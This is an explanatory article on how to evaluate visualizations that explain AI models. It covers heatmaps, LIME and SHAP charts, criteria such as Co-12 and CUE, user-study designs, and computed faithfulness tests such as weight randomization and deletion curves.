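# How to judge visualizations that explain AI models: criteria and user studies

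## How a model's behaviour is turned into a picture, and what a reader has to get from it

An explanation visualization is a picture or chart that shows why an AI model gave a particular output, or what some part of the model has learned. Common kinds include a photograph with colour over the areas that counted most towards its classification, and a bar chart of the factors behind a predicted price. People make these pictures because they can rarely see how a modern model works by inspecting it directly. A neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers inside it mean little individually. Developers use the pictures to look for faults in a model. Doctors, loan officers and other users may see them next to an output they must accept or reject.

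Most explanation visualizations start from feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to the model's output. A heatmap, which many researchers call a saliency map, shows these scores as colour or brightness over an image, a text or a curve. For tabular data, a feature-importance chart shows them as bars or arrows.

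### From the model's output to the reader's decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a medical example that includes every step. A model receives a patient's record and predicts flu. An explanation method scores the entries in the record, with "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards flu and "no fatigue" counting against it. Software draws the scores as a short list, showing supporting evidence in green and contrary evidence in red. A doctor reads the list, compares it with medical knowledge, and decides whether to trust the prediction. Any of these steps can go wrong, and it is easy to mistake a fault in one for a fault in another.

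An explanation can look wrong because the model is relying on irrelevant clues. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the model had learned to rely on it. Marking down an explanation because it looks wrong may therefore penalize it for accurately showing a flaw in the model.

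The scores may also misrepresent the model. Explanation methods usually replace a complicated calculation with a simpler one, which may be unable to express what happened. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A method that can only score separate patches of the image cannot show that the overall tint was the reason. An explanation's faithfulness (some authors say correctness or fidelity) is how accurately it reflects what drove the output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that users cannot check faithfulness themselves, and different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output.

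Then someone has to draw the scores, which means choosing colours, a layout and a cut-off. These choices don't change the scores, but they affect what a reader can get from them. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pale yellow on white, which can make an important region hard to see. A chart with room for ten rows has to drop or merge the remaining features.

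Labarta and colleagues divide the reading of a visualization into perception, comprehension and interpretation. Their example is a heatmap for a photograph that a model has classified as a tench, a freshwater fish. The reader notices a red region in the middle (perception), knows that red marks a high score (comprehension), and combines this with knowledge of the model, its data and the explanation method to reach a conclusion about why the model answered "tench" (interpretation). Much can go wrong during interpretation because a heatmap can only show where the relevant information is, not what the model does with it, a limit that Müller (2024) stresses in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Red over the fish's body would fit a model that responds to the outline just as well as one that responds to the texture of the scales. The reader has to infer which feature matters, and may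 do so without noticing.

A reader can understand the picture and still act on it badly. A convincing picture may encourage over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it is convincing, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. Readers can also make the opposite error and reject a correct output because its explanation looks odd.

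### How the main kinds of picture are computed

**Heatmaps over images.** *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that measures how strongly each of a network's late-stage feature maps raises the score for a chosen class, then adds the maps together with those strengths as weights. A feature map records where in the image one of the network's learned filters responded. In the networks the paper describes, the last maps have only 14 × 14 cells, so the soft blob in the heatmap is a grid of 196 values stretched over the photograph, and its exact outline means little. The method also sets negative values to zero, which removes any evidence against the class.

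Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs, until every pixel has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In the simplest version of the rule, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, the inputs receive 8 and −2, which add up to 6. Shares can therefore be negative, so the heatmap needs colours for both signs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows a common scheme for tissue images, in which red marks relevance for the class, blue marks relevance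 against it, and zero is in the middle of the colour scale.

LIME hides random parts of the input, records the model's output each time, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as scores. Altered inputs that are closer to the original count for more in the fit. For photographs, the parts are patches of similar pixels, which LIME hides by turning them grey. LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals, so it works on any classifier, whereas Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network, the type that scans an image with small filters. Many recent image models are vision transformers, which lack convolutional layers. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes replacements for Grad-CAM that combine gradients with the transformer's attention scores, which are internal weights that set how much each part of the image draws on the others. These methods also produce heatmaps,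 which pose the same problems for readers.

**Highlighted text.** The same methods work on words. Ribeiro and colleagues coloured the words that LIME scored highest and put a bar chart of the weights beside the text. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains how layer-wise relevance propagation gives every word a value, which can count for the class, count against it, or be near zero.

**Feature-importance charts.** LIME's weights can be plotted directly as a bar chart. The other common source of values for these charts is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP adds the feature values one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The house-price example below shows this calculation.

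A **feature visualization** is a synthetic image made to activate one internal unit of a network as strongly as possible. It is meant to show what the unit responds to in general, not to explain a particular input or output. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the main difficulty, which is that without further constraints the program produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything. Researchers therefore blur or jitter the image as it develops, or steer it towards the statistics of real photographs. Strong steering gives more natural pictures but makes it harder to tell which parts come from the network and which from the steering.

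A single image can also mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit responds to. The optimized image for one unit suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had a fur-like texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

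### One house price, three charts

Suppose a model predicts house prices from two features, the number of rooms and the local crime rate. Its average prediction over many houses, called the base value in SHAP, is 200,000. For one house, it predicts 230,000. The table shows invented figures for the model's average prediction when it receives only some of this house's features.

| Details supplied | Expected price |
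|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Rooms only | 255,000 |
| Crime rate only | 185,000 |
| Both | 230,000 |

Adding rooms first raises the expected price by 55,000. Adding them after the crime rate raises it by 45,000. The average, 50,000, is the SHAP value for rooms. The crime rate lowers the price by 15,000 if it comes first and by 25,000 if it comes second, so its value is −20,000. The contributions then add up to the prediction:

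200,000 + 50,000 − 20,000 = 230,000

SHAP divides a prediction among the features so that their shares add up to the model's output, a property called additivity. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the prediction has this property and meets two other conditions: a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the shares add up to the output. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so software often estimates them.

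The same three numbers can become quite different pictures.

A *bar chart* has two bars that start from a common zero line. The bar for rooms extends 50,000 to the right and the bar for crime extends 20,000 to the left. A reader can compare them at a glance, but a plain bar chart doesn't show the base value or the final price.

A *waterfall plot* places the bars end to end. In the standard design, described in the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the reader starts with the base value at the bottom and works upwards. Red bars show increases and blue bars show decreases. The largest contributions are at the top, so the blue crime bar comes first, running from 200,000 down to 180,000, and the red rooms bar then runs from 180,000 up to 230,000. The chart shows how the contributions add up, but the intermediate value of 180,000 means very little. It appears only because the chart has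 to draw averaged contributions in some order. The model never predicts 180,000 in this example, and its expected prediction given only the crime rate is 185,000.

A *force plot* puts everything on one horizontal line. The red and blue segments meet at the prediction, 230,000. The red segments run from 180,000 to 230,000, as if pushing the price up from the left, and the blue segments run from 230,000 to 250,000, as if pushing it down from the right. A mark at 200,000 shows the base value. The segments are the same lengths as in the bar chart, but the reader has to learn that increases are shown on the left.

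All three charts make it easy to mistake a feature's contribution for the effect of changing that feature. A contribution of 50,000 compares this house with the model's average prediction. It does not mean that one more room would add 50,000, or anything at all. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, contrast this with LIME, whose weights do approximate how the output responds to a small change in a feature. A SHAP bar chart and a LIME bar chart can therefore look identical but need different readings. In the study, most participants used SHAP values to draw conclusions about the effect of changing a feature, although the values cannot support such conclusions. Neither method shows how real house prices would change if crime fell.

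### How experiments measure what readers get

Researchers can ask people to rate how well they understand such a picture, or give them a task with right answers, such as identifying which feature lowered the price most. The ratings measure perceived understanding, and the task measures comprehension, which is what readers can correctly state from the picture. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, reports that the two often disagree.

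A reader can answer every question about a chart and still have little idea how the model behaves. Forward simulation tests whether the reader can predict that behaviour. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the house example, participants might have to say whether the model would price a new house above 250,000.

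Asking people to predict a model's output is a poor test if the explanation reveals that output, as many do. A waterfall plot, for example, ends at the prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Hase and Bansal also balanced inputs the model got right with inputs it got wrong. Otherwise, a participant could ignore the model and give the true answer, which would match the output of a model with 90% accuracy nine times in ten.

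In a related task, counterfactual simulation, participants predict how the model would respond to a changed input. Researchers also use this task for language models, for instance in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

A score on any of these tasks means little without something to compare it with. The chance level is the score that guessing would produce. Baer and colleagues asked participants which of two equally common classes a simulated AI would choose, so guessing would give 50%. On a test of 20 such questions, about one guesser in eight would get 13 or more right, which is a reason to look at group results and be wary of single high scores. The baseline condition is a comparison group, or set of trials, with no explanation or a simpler one. People who see a model's output and a heatmap may well do better than people working alone, but the output could account for the whole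 gain. To isolate the heatmap's effect, the baseline has to include the output too.

Researchers also have to decide how many versions each participant sees. In a between-participants design, each person sees one version, and the researchers compare groups. Slightly more than half of the studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* work this way. Seeing one version cannot influence how a person handles another, but the groups have to be large enough for differences between individuals to even out. Baer and colleagues, for example, recruited 200 people for four groups. In a within-participants design, which about 30% of the studies use, everyone sees every version, and the researchers compare each person's results across versions. This takes fewer people, so it suits research with scarce experts, such as a study with five radiologists. However, people learn as they go and may do better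 with the last version because of practice, so researchers vary the order to compensate. Collaris and colleagues mixed the two designs, giving each person two of the three charts in varying order.

Any explanation visualization raises three questions: is it faithful to the model, do readers understand it, and does it help them with a task? A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. If the model in the house example had relied on the postcode instead, a buyer could read "+50,000 for rooms" correctly and learn something false about the model. Even if the chart were faithful and the buyer understood every bar, they might still pay too much for the house.

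## Criteria proposed for a good explanation picture

Researchers have broken faithfulness, understanding and usefulness down into many narrower criteria. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report in *Explainability in Focus*. Many of these properties overlap. Most apply to any explanation of a model, including written ones, and only a few concern the drawing itself.

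### Computed tests, simplified tasks and real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use.

In *application-grounded evaluation*, the intended users do their actual work, or part of it, with the help of an explanation. For example, doctors might diagnose patients while researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how well people do when another person explains the case. This baseline is demanding because a chart could improve diagnoses and still help less than a colleague's explanation.

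*Human-grounded evaluation* uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one, usually with laypeople. Examples include forward simulation and asking people which of two explanations is better. These studies are cheaper and easier to control. For example, researchers can test which explanations people understand best under time pressure.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. Researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation.

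The less demanding levels of evaluation rest on more assumptions. For example, counting features measures quality only if people do better with fewer of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend computed measures mainly for kinds of explanation already validated in experiments with people. They also accept these measures for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Simplified tasks may not predict real performance either. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that forward simulation is a poor guide to success in real tasks.

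Many researchers have skipped all three levels. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported the method only with a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users.

### The Co-12 properties

The three levels describe how to run an evaluation but not which qualities to look for. Nauta and colleagues collected such qualities from earlier work and condensed them into twelve, which they call the Co-12 properties.

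| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model |
| | Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| | Covariate complexity | Its features, and the ways they interact, make sense to people |
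| Presentation | Compactness | It is short and avoids repetition |
| | Composition | Its format and organization make it clear |
| | Confidence | It shows how certain the model or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the reader's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | It fits what the reader already knows and believes |
| | Controllability | The reader can interact with it or change it |

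Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into two parts: how much of the model's output an explanation accounts for, and how much of the model's calculation it describes. The bars of the SHAP waterfall plot for the house lead from the average prediction to the predicted price, so the chart accounts for the whole output. But it shows almost nothing of how the model calculated a price from rooms and crime. A full description would list every operation in the model, which few readers could use.

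Covariate complexity helps explain why LIME scores patches of a photograph instead of single pixels. People can recognize a patch as an ear or a wheel, but they can't interpret a pixel by itself. An explanation can therefore use different features from the ones the model receives.

The list is an uneven guide to pictures because half of its properties concern content that exists before anything is drawn. Composition is the property closest to the drawing, but the format comparisons that Nauta and colleagues cite for it involve decision tables, decision trees and logical sentences, not heatmaps.

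Researchers who use the list may also leave out the properties that involve readers. *EXCODER* (2026), which presents a way of explaining models that classify time series, uses Co-12 as a checklist and covers correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by whether different explanation methods agree. This is easy to compute, but two methods can agree on an explanation that readers would find absurd.

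### Faithful pictures and plausible pictures

Correctness and coherence are the Co-12 names for faithfulness and plausibility. People easily confuse the two because a good explanation of a good model usually has both.

Nauta and colleagues use an edge detector, a simple program that marks where brightness changes sharply, to show that a picture can be plausible without being faithful. Given a photograph of a bird, it traces the bird's outline. The edge detector has no access to the model and would draw the same outline whatever the model answered, but someone who knows that the model answered "bird" could easily take the outline for an explanation. Some heatmaps look very similar to an edge detector's output, so a viewer cannot tell by looking whether they depend on the model.

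Conversely, the newsgroup classifier did rely on the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so highlighting that word is accurate even though it looks like a mistake.

This distinction limits what user studies can show. People asked to choose the better of two heatmaps will tend to pick the one that marks what they would have looked at themselves. For this reason, some of the researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite object that user studies favour simple, expected explanations over ones that reflect the model more closely. The objection is strong against studies that ask for people's preferences, but weaker against studies that measure performance on a task, because an unfaithful explanation should lead people to wrong answers, at least if the task depends on knowing what the model does.

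Not everyone wants explanations to be faithful in this sense. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarize, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. Such an argument could be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to accept the answer. It would be less useful to a developer checking whether a model relies on words like "Posting".

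### Criteria for the drawing

Labarta and colleagues' CUE model (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations) is the most detailed proposal about the picture itself. It matches each mental step (perception, comprehension and interpretation) to one property of an explanation.

**Legibility** supports perception. A legible heatmap has strong contrast and clear boundaries, so the viewer can pick out the important regions.

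**Readability** helps readers understand the picture. Labarta and colleagues compare a decision tree with at most five layers, which a reader can follow from top to bottom, with one that has more than 20 nested branches. Few people could keep track of the larger tree, even if every label were legible.

**Interpretability** means that an explanation helps people understand the reason for a decision. A good example is a message telling a loan applicant that their income is $5,000 below the $50,000 needed for approval. A poor example is a statement that the output "reflects input patterns", which is easy to read but gives no reason for the decision.

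In the CUE model, success also depends on the display, the reader's goals, and what the reader knows about how such pictures work, the subject, the AI model and the explanation method. A radiologist who has used heatmaps before may therefore be able to read one that a colleague new to heatmaps can't.

The model helps locate a fault. Changing the colours may help viewers who can't find the red region, but it probably won't help those who find it and draw the wrong conclusion about the AI model. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that readers may move back and forth between the steps or guess, and that their goals may change along the way. The model also covers static pictures better than interactive ones.

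Measuring the steps separately is harder. In their experiment on heatmap colours, Labarta and colleagues measured perception by ratings of effort, comprehension by ratings of confidence, and interpretation by judgements of whether the AI was right. Confidence is a weak measure of comprehension because people can be confident and wrong. A question such as "Which region has the highest score?" would have tested comprehension more directly.

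Charts are often judged on fidelity (the marks match the data), expressiveness (the chart brings out what matters in the data) and aesthetics (the layout and colours look good). All three apply to explanation visualizations, but "fidelity" can cause confusion. If SHAP software estimates a contribution of 50,000 for rooms and draws a bar of that length, the chart matches its data, but it is still unfaithful to the model if the estimate is wrong. A well-drawn chart may even make a bad estimate more convincing.

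### What the reader wants to do

Liao and colleagues argue that no single ranking of criteria suits every purpose. They listed twelve criteria of their own and asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5 in different situations. Each expert rated the criteria for up to six situations in one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan decisions. The crowd workers rated them for five situations, all involving an AI that advises on investments.

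Faithfulness came first overall, with an average of 4.31. Close behind were translucence (4.27), meaning that the explanation is open about its own limits, and communicating the AI's uncertainty (4.20). Compactness (3.22) and novelty (2.93) came last. The order depended on the purpose:

- For auditing a model, such as checking that it complies with the law, faithfulness rose to 4.66 and completeness to 4.28.
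- For deciding whether to follow a recommendation, completeness fell to 3.34, and uncertainty came first with 4.31.
- For getting to know what an AI can do, ease of understanding tied for first place at 4.24, ahead of faithfulness at 4.10.

The type of application made no significant difference among the experts. A picture for auditing a medical model may therefore have more in common with one for auditing a hiring model than with one for helping a doctor make a diagnosis.

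Translucence and uncertainty were rated highly, but an ordinary heatmap or SHAP bar chart shows neither how far the reader can trust the scores nor how sure the model is. The two groups also disagreed about personalization, which crowd workers rated 3.88 overall and experts 3.14.

These ratings are opinions about short descriptions of criteria, from fairly small groups. The participants did not use an explanation for the tasks in question, and they may not know what would help them. Compactness could matter more to someone facing a crowded chart than to someone reading the word in a survey. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to calculate how well a method suits each purpose. However, most of the ratings lie between 3 and 4.5, so a weighted average would usually be close to an unweighted one.

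People may also need different kinds of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding through six abilities, which Labarta and colleagues list as recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Someone may have one of these abilities but not another. For example, a buyer might be able to predict that a fourth bedroom would raise the house-price model's estimate without being able to explain why. A developer might need to design a better model, while an applicant turned down for a loan might mainly want to assess whether the decision was fair.

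On this view, forward simulation measures only how well people can predict the model's output. Good results would not show that a chart helps people judge fairness or correct the model, so a study has to test the ability its users need.

### "Why this class?" and "why not that one?"

Even two people with the same purpose may ask different questions about an output. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes two distinctions among the questions people use heatmaps to answer. A question can be about one answer ("Why a husky?") or a comparison ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). It can also be about a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs.

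Different questions about the same image may need different heatmaps. Fur texture might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the model predicted a dog and not a cat. A standard Grad-CAM heatmap shows the evidence for one class, so a viewer who reads it as a comparison may conclude that the red region ruled out the alternative, when the same region might support both classes.

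Elisha and colleagues proposed four computed scores for questions that existing tests neglect. For each score, a program makes the kind of heatmap that fits the question, then blacks out the top 10% of its pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. It records the model's class probabilities at every step and combines the results into one number.

| Score | Example question | What raises the score as the pixels disappear |
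|---|---|---|
| Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | With the evidence for "convertible" over "sports car" blacked out, "sports car" stays far ahead |
| Class group contrastivity (CGC) | Why a sports car and not another car? | "Sports car" loses probability and other cars gain it |
| Pointwise group score (PGS) | Why a car? | The classes in the car group lose probability on average |
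| Contrastive group score (CGS) | Why a car and not a truck? | Cars lose probability and trucks gain it |

Elisha and colleagues tested several heatmap methods on four image classifiers. Iterated integrated attributions, which combines information from several layers of the network, scored best on all four measures. Three of the four authors had helped develop it. On one classifier, its CCS was 25.07 on the ImageNet photographs, compared with 22.64 for Grad-CAM. Scores for the two group questions, PGS and CGS, were consistently higher than CCS and CGC. Elisha and colleagues infer that broad groups are easier to explain than single classes, but this does not follow from the scores alone, because the four formulas average different quantities.

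"Sports car" is the model's top answer, so it is ahead before the program removes anything, and the CCS formula doesn't subtract this lead. A heatmap that marked only empty background would leave most of the lead intact at first, so it could score well without showing any difference between the two cars.

The classification of questions is more persuasive than the scores. It gives a good reason to state the question in a heatmap's caption, since viewers can't tell from the picture alone which question it answers. All four scores are computed, so they cannot show whether viewers ask these questions or whether a comparative heatmap helps answer them.

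### Plans for putting the criteria to use

The researchers who met in spring 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, wanted to turn such lists into experiments that others could reuse. They thought Liao and colleagues' list focused too much on technical properties and neglected matters such as trust, mental effort and how well people perform with the AI.

The paper's own proposal specifies where the evidence for each criterion should come from. Evidence of fidelity, the paper's term for faithfulness, comes from the model. Evidence of stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, also comes mainly from the model, though people may have to decide which inputs count as similar. Questionnaires measure perceived understanding and self-reported trust. Observing people as they do a task measures actual understanding, appropriate reliance, and the joint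 performance of person and AI.

The seminar's participants recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because people who overestimate how well they understand a system may use it too much. They also separate trust from reliance. A nurse may rely on an AI's advice without trusting it, because there is no time to check.

In one of their sample studies, nurses decide which patient should get a hospital's only free intensive-care bed. They first choose without help, then see the AI's ranking and choose again. The baseline group sees only the ranking, while two other groups also see an explanation, each of a different kind. The AI is right in 80% of cases, so the nurses' final choices can show both over-reliance (accepting a wrong recommendation) and under-reliance (rejecting a correct one).

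In another proposed study, medical experts would correct a model that classifies tumour images. Each expert would see 20 images, three of which the model misclassifies, because more mistakes might destroy the experts' trust. Each expert would then have only three chances to catch an error, so the study would need many experts, who are hard to recruit.

The participants also want researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim want experiments with people to come before computed measures, but the two positions are compatible if they apply to different criteria. Researchers need people to find out whether short charts are easier to understand, but they can check beforehand, without such experiments, whether a chart matches the model. This avoids wasting nurses' time on unfaithful charts.

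### Criteria that conflict

No picture can satisfy every criterion, and the clearest conflict is between completeness and compactness. If a model uses 60 features, a chart that shows them all is hard to read, but one limited to the top ten leaves out 50. Merging the other 50 into one bar keeps the total correct but hides which of them mattered.

Liao and colleagues identify several other conflicts. Faithfulness can conflict with stability, because faithful explanations of a model that reacts erratically to small changes must change just as erratically, and smoothing them would hide the model's fault. Faithfulness also conflicts with coherence when the model has learned something that people find odd. Coherence conflicts with novelty because an explanation cannot both confirm what readers believe and surprise them.

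*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) treats coherence and novelty as the ends of one scale, called information expectedness. Readers may lose interest in an explanation that tells them nothing new and dismiss one that is too surprising. The best explanation would then fall somewhere in between, so a higher score for either would not always be better.

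Measurements can show how severely criteria conflict. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve heatmap methods on one set of bird photographs, and none came first on every measure. FinerCAM highlighted the smallest share of the image, 10%, compared with 23% for Grad-CAM. Its faithfulness score was only slightly lower (0.166 against 0.177), but its heatmaps changed the most when the researchers altered the photographs. KPCA-CAM had the most stable heatmaps but a faithfulness score of only 0.127.

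### Different names for the same thing

Much of the apparent variety among the criteria is a matter of vocabulary.

| Idea | Nauta and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches what drove the output | Correctness | Faithfulness | Correctness | Part of fidelity |
| Leaves nothing important out | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness | Part of fidelity |
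| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity | Stability | Continuity | Part of continuity |
| Is short | Compactness | Compactness | Size | Part of understandability |
| Fits what the reader believes | Coherence | Coherence | Part of information expectedness | Part of understandability |

Using one word for several meanings causes more trouble. Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations, a test that methods with random sampling, such as LIME, can fail. Other researchers apply the word to similar inputs, so two papers could both report high consistency after testing different things. "Completeness" is also ambiguous. Liao and colleagues use it both for covering everything the AI uses and for helping people understand many of its outputs, whereas Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues have a separate term, "representativeness", for explanations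 that hold across many cases.

### Criteria that need people

Researchers can compute faithfulness and stability from the model and its explanations. They can measure compactness by counting bars or highlighted pixels, but a count doesn't show whether readers got the information they needed. Wan and colleagues measured understandability by the share of the image that was highlighted, so a heatmap with one tiny dot would score very well whether or not anyone understood it.

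Other criteria depend on the reader. Liao and colleagues hold that coherence, novelty and personalization should ideally be measured by asking people, and that actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps someone decide what to do next, must be measured either by asking people or by giving them a task. In the scheme of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, satisfaction, trust, understanding, reliance and task performance can be measured only after people have seen the explanation.

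Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also sorted existing measures by the stage they apply to: generating the explanation, its content, its format, or communicating it to a person. They found few for format, the stage at which scores become a picture. They suggest adapting measures from chart design, such as the data-ink ratio (the share of a chart's ink that represents data). An adapted measure could test whether the most important features get the most ink. It would detect a large, bright bar for a minor feature, but only a test with readers could show whether they noticed the right bar and understood it.

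## Tests of faithfulness that need no human participants

Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers don't know in advance which pixels a model relied on, so they can't check a heatmap directly against them. Most computed tests instead change the model or the image and check whether the heatmap or the output responds as it should. Others compare the heatmap with a location that people have marked. These tests are for feature attributions, mainly heatmaps over images, and feature visualizations need separate checks.

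### Scrambling the model

A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it combines its inputs. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change when someone replaces those weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The first test measures how much an image's heatmap changes when the model's weights are scrambled. The scrambling starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input, to show at what point the heatmap changes. The score is the similarity between the old and new heatmaps. One way to measure it is rank correlation, which is 1 if both heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

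For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorized the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heatmap for a scan stays the same when the diagnoses are randomized, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

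Grad-CAM passed both tests. So did the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation failed. It traces the score back to the pixels but discards negative signals on the way, which produces crisp, attractive heatmaps. These heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they were among the most similar to an edge detector's output.

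The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. This method adds up the gradients as the image goes from blank to complete, then multiplies the total by the pixel values, so the image itself shows through in the heatmap. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, had changed, and someone looking at the picture could easily miss this. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

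If a method fails these tests, that is a good reason not to use it to look for faults in a model. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, because a program that turned the model's weights into random speckles would also pass.

Researchers still use the weight test to rule methods out. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, applied it to a model that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans. When they scrambled only the final, classifying layer, heatmaps from LayerCAM still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals, and those from Eigen-CAM did not change. The correlation for Grad-CAM fell to 0.33. When they scrambled deeper layers, most of the other methods differed by less than the variation between random draws, so the test could not rank them.

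### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, are the most common computed tests. For a deletion curve, a program records the model's score for a class, replaces the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest with filler, and records the score again. It continues down the ranking until it has replaced the whole image. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve.

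Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, A, B, C and D. One heatmap ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse. The table shows invented scores.

| Share of image replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heatmap (A, B, C, D) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second heatmap (D, C, B, A) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

To find the area, take the average of each pair of neighbouring scores and multiply it by the width of the step, which is 0.25:

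First heatmap: 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375

Second heatmap: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.25) = 0.60

The first heatmap does better because it has the smaller area. Nguyen and colleagues describe an older version of the test that averages the drops from the starting score. Higher is better on that measure, and the first heatmap gets 0.625 and the second 0.40.

The table also shows that a region's effect can depend on which other regions have been replaced. Replacing B lowers the score by 0.30 if A is still there, but by 0.20 if A has already been replaced. A heatmap cannot show this difference because it gives B only one value.

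In the insertion test, the program starts with an image that is all filler and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. For the first heatmap, the scores would be 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, with an area of 0.60. These are the second heatmap's deletion scores in reverse, because restoring regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. Here it would be 0.225 for the first heatmap and −0.225 for the second.

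The two tests usually add more information than in this example, because researchers tend to use a different filler for each. Møller and colleagues follow the common practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. *FRInGe* (2026) instead uses blur for both, averaging over a window about a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side.

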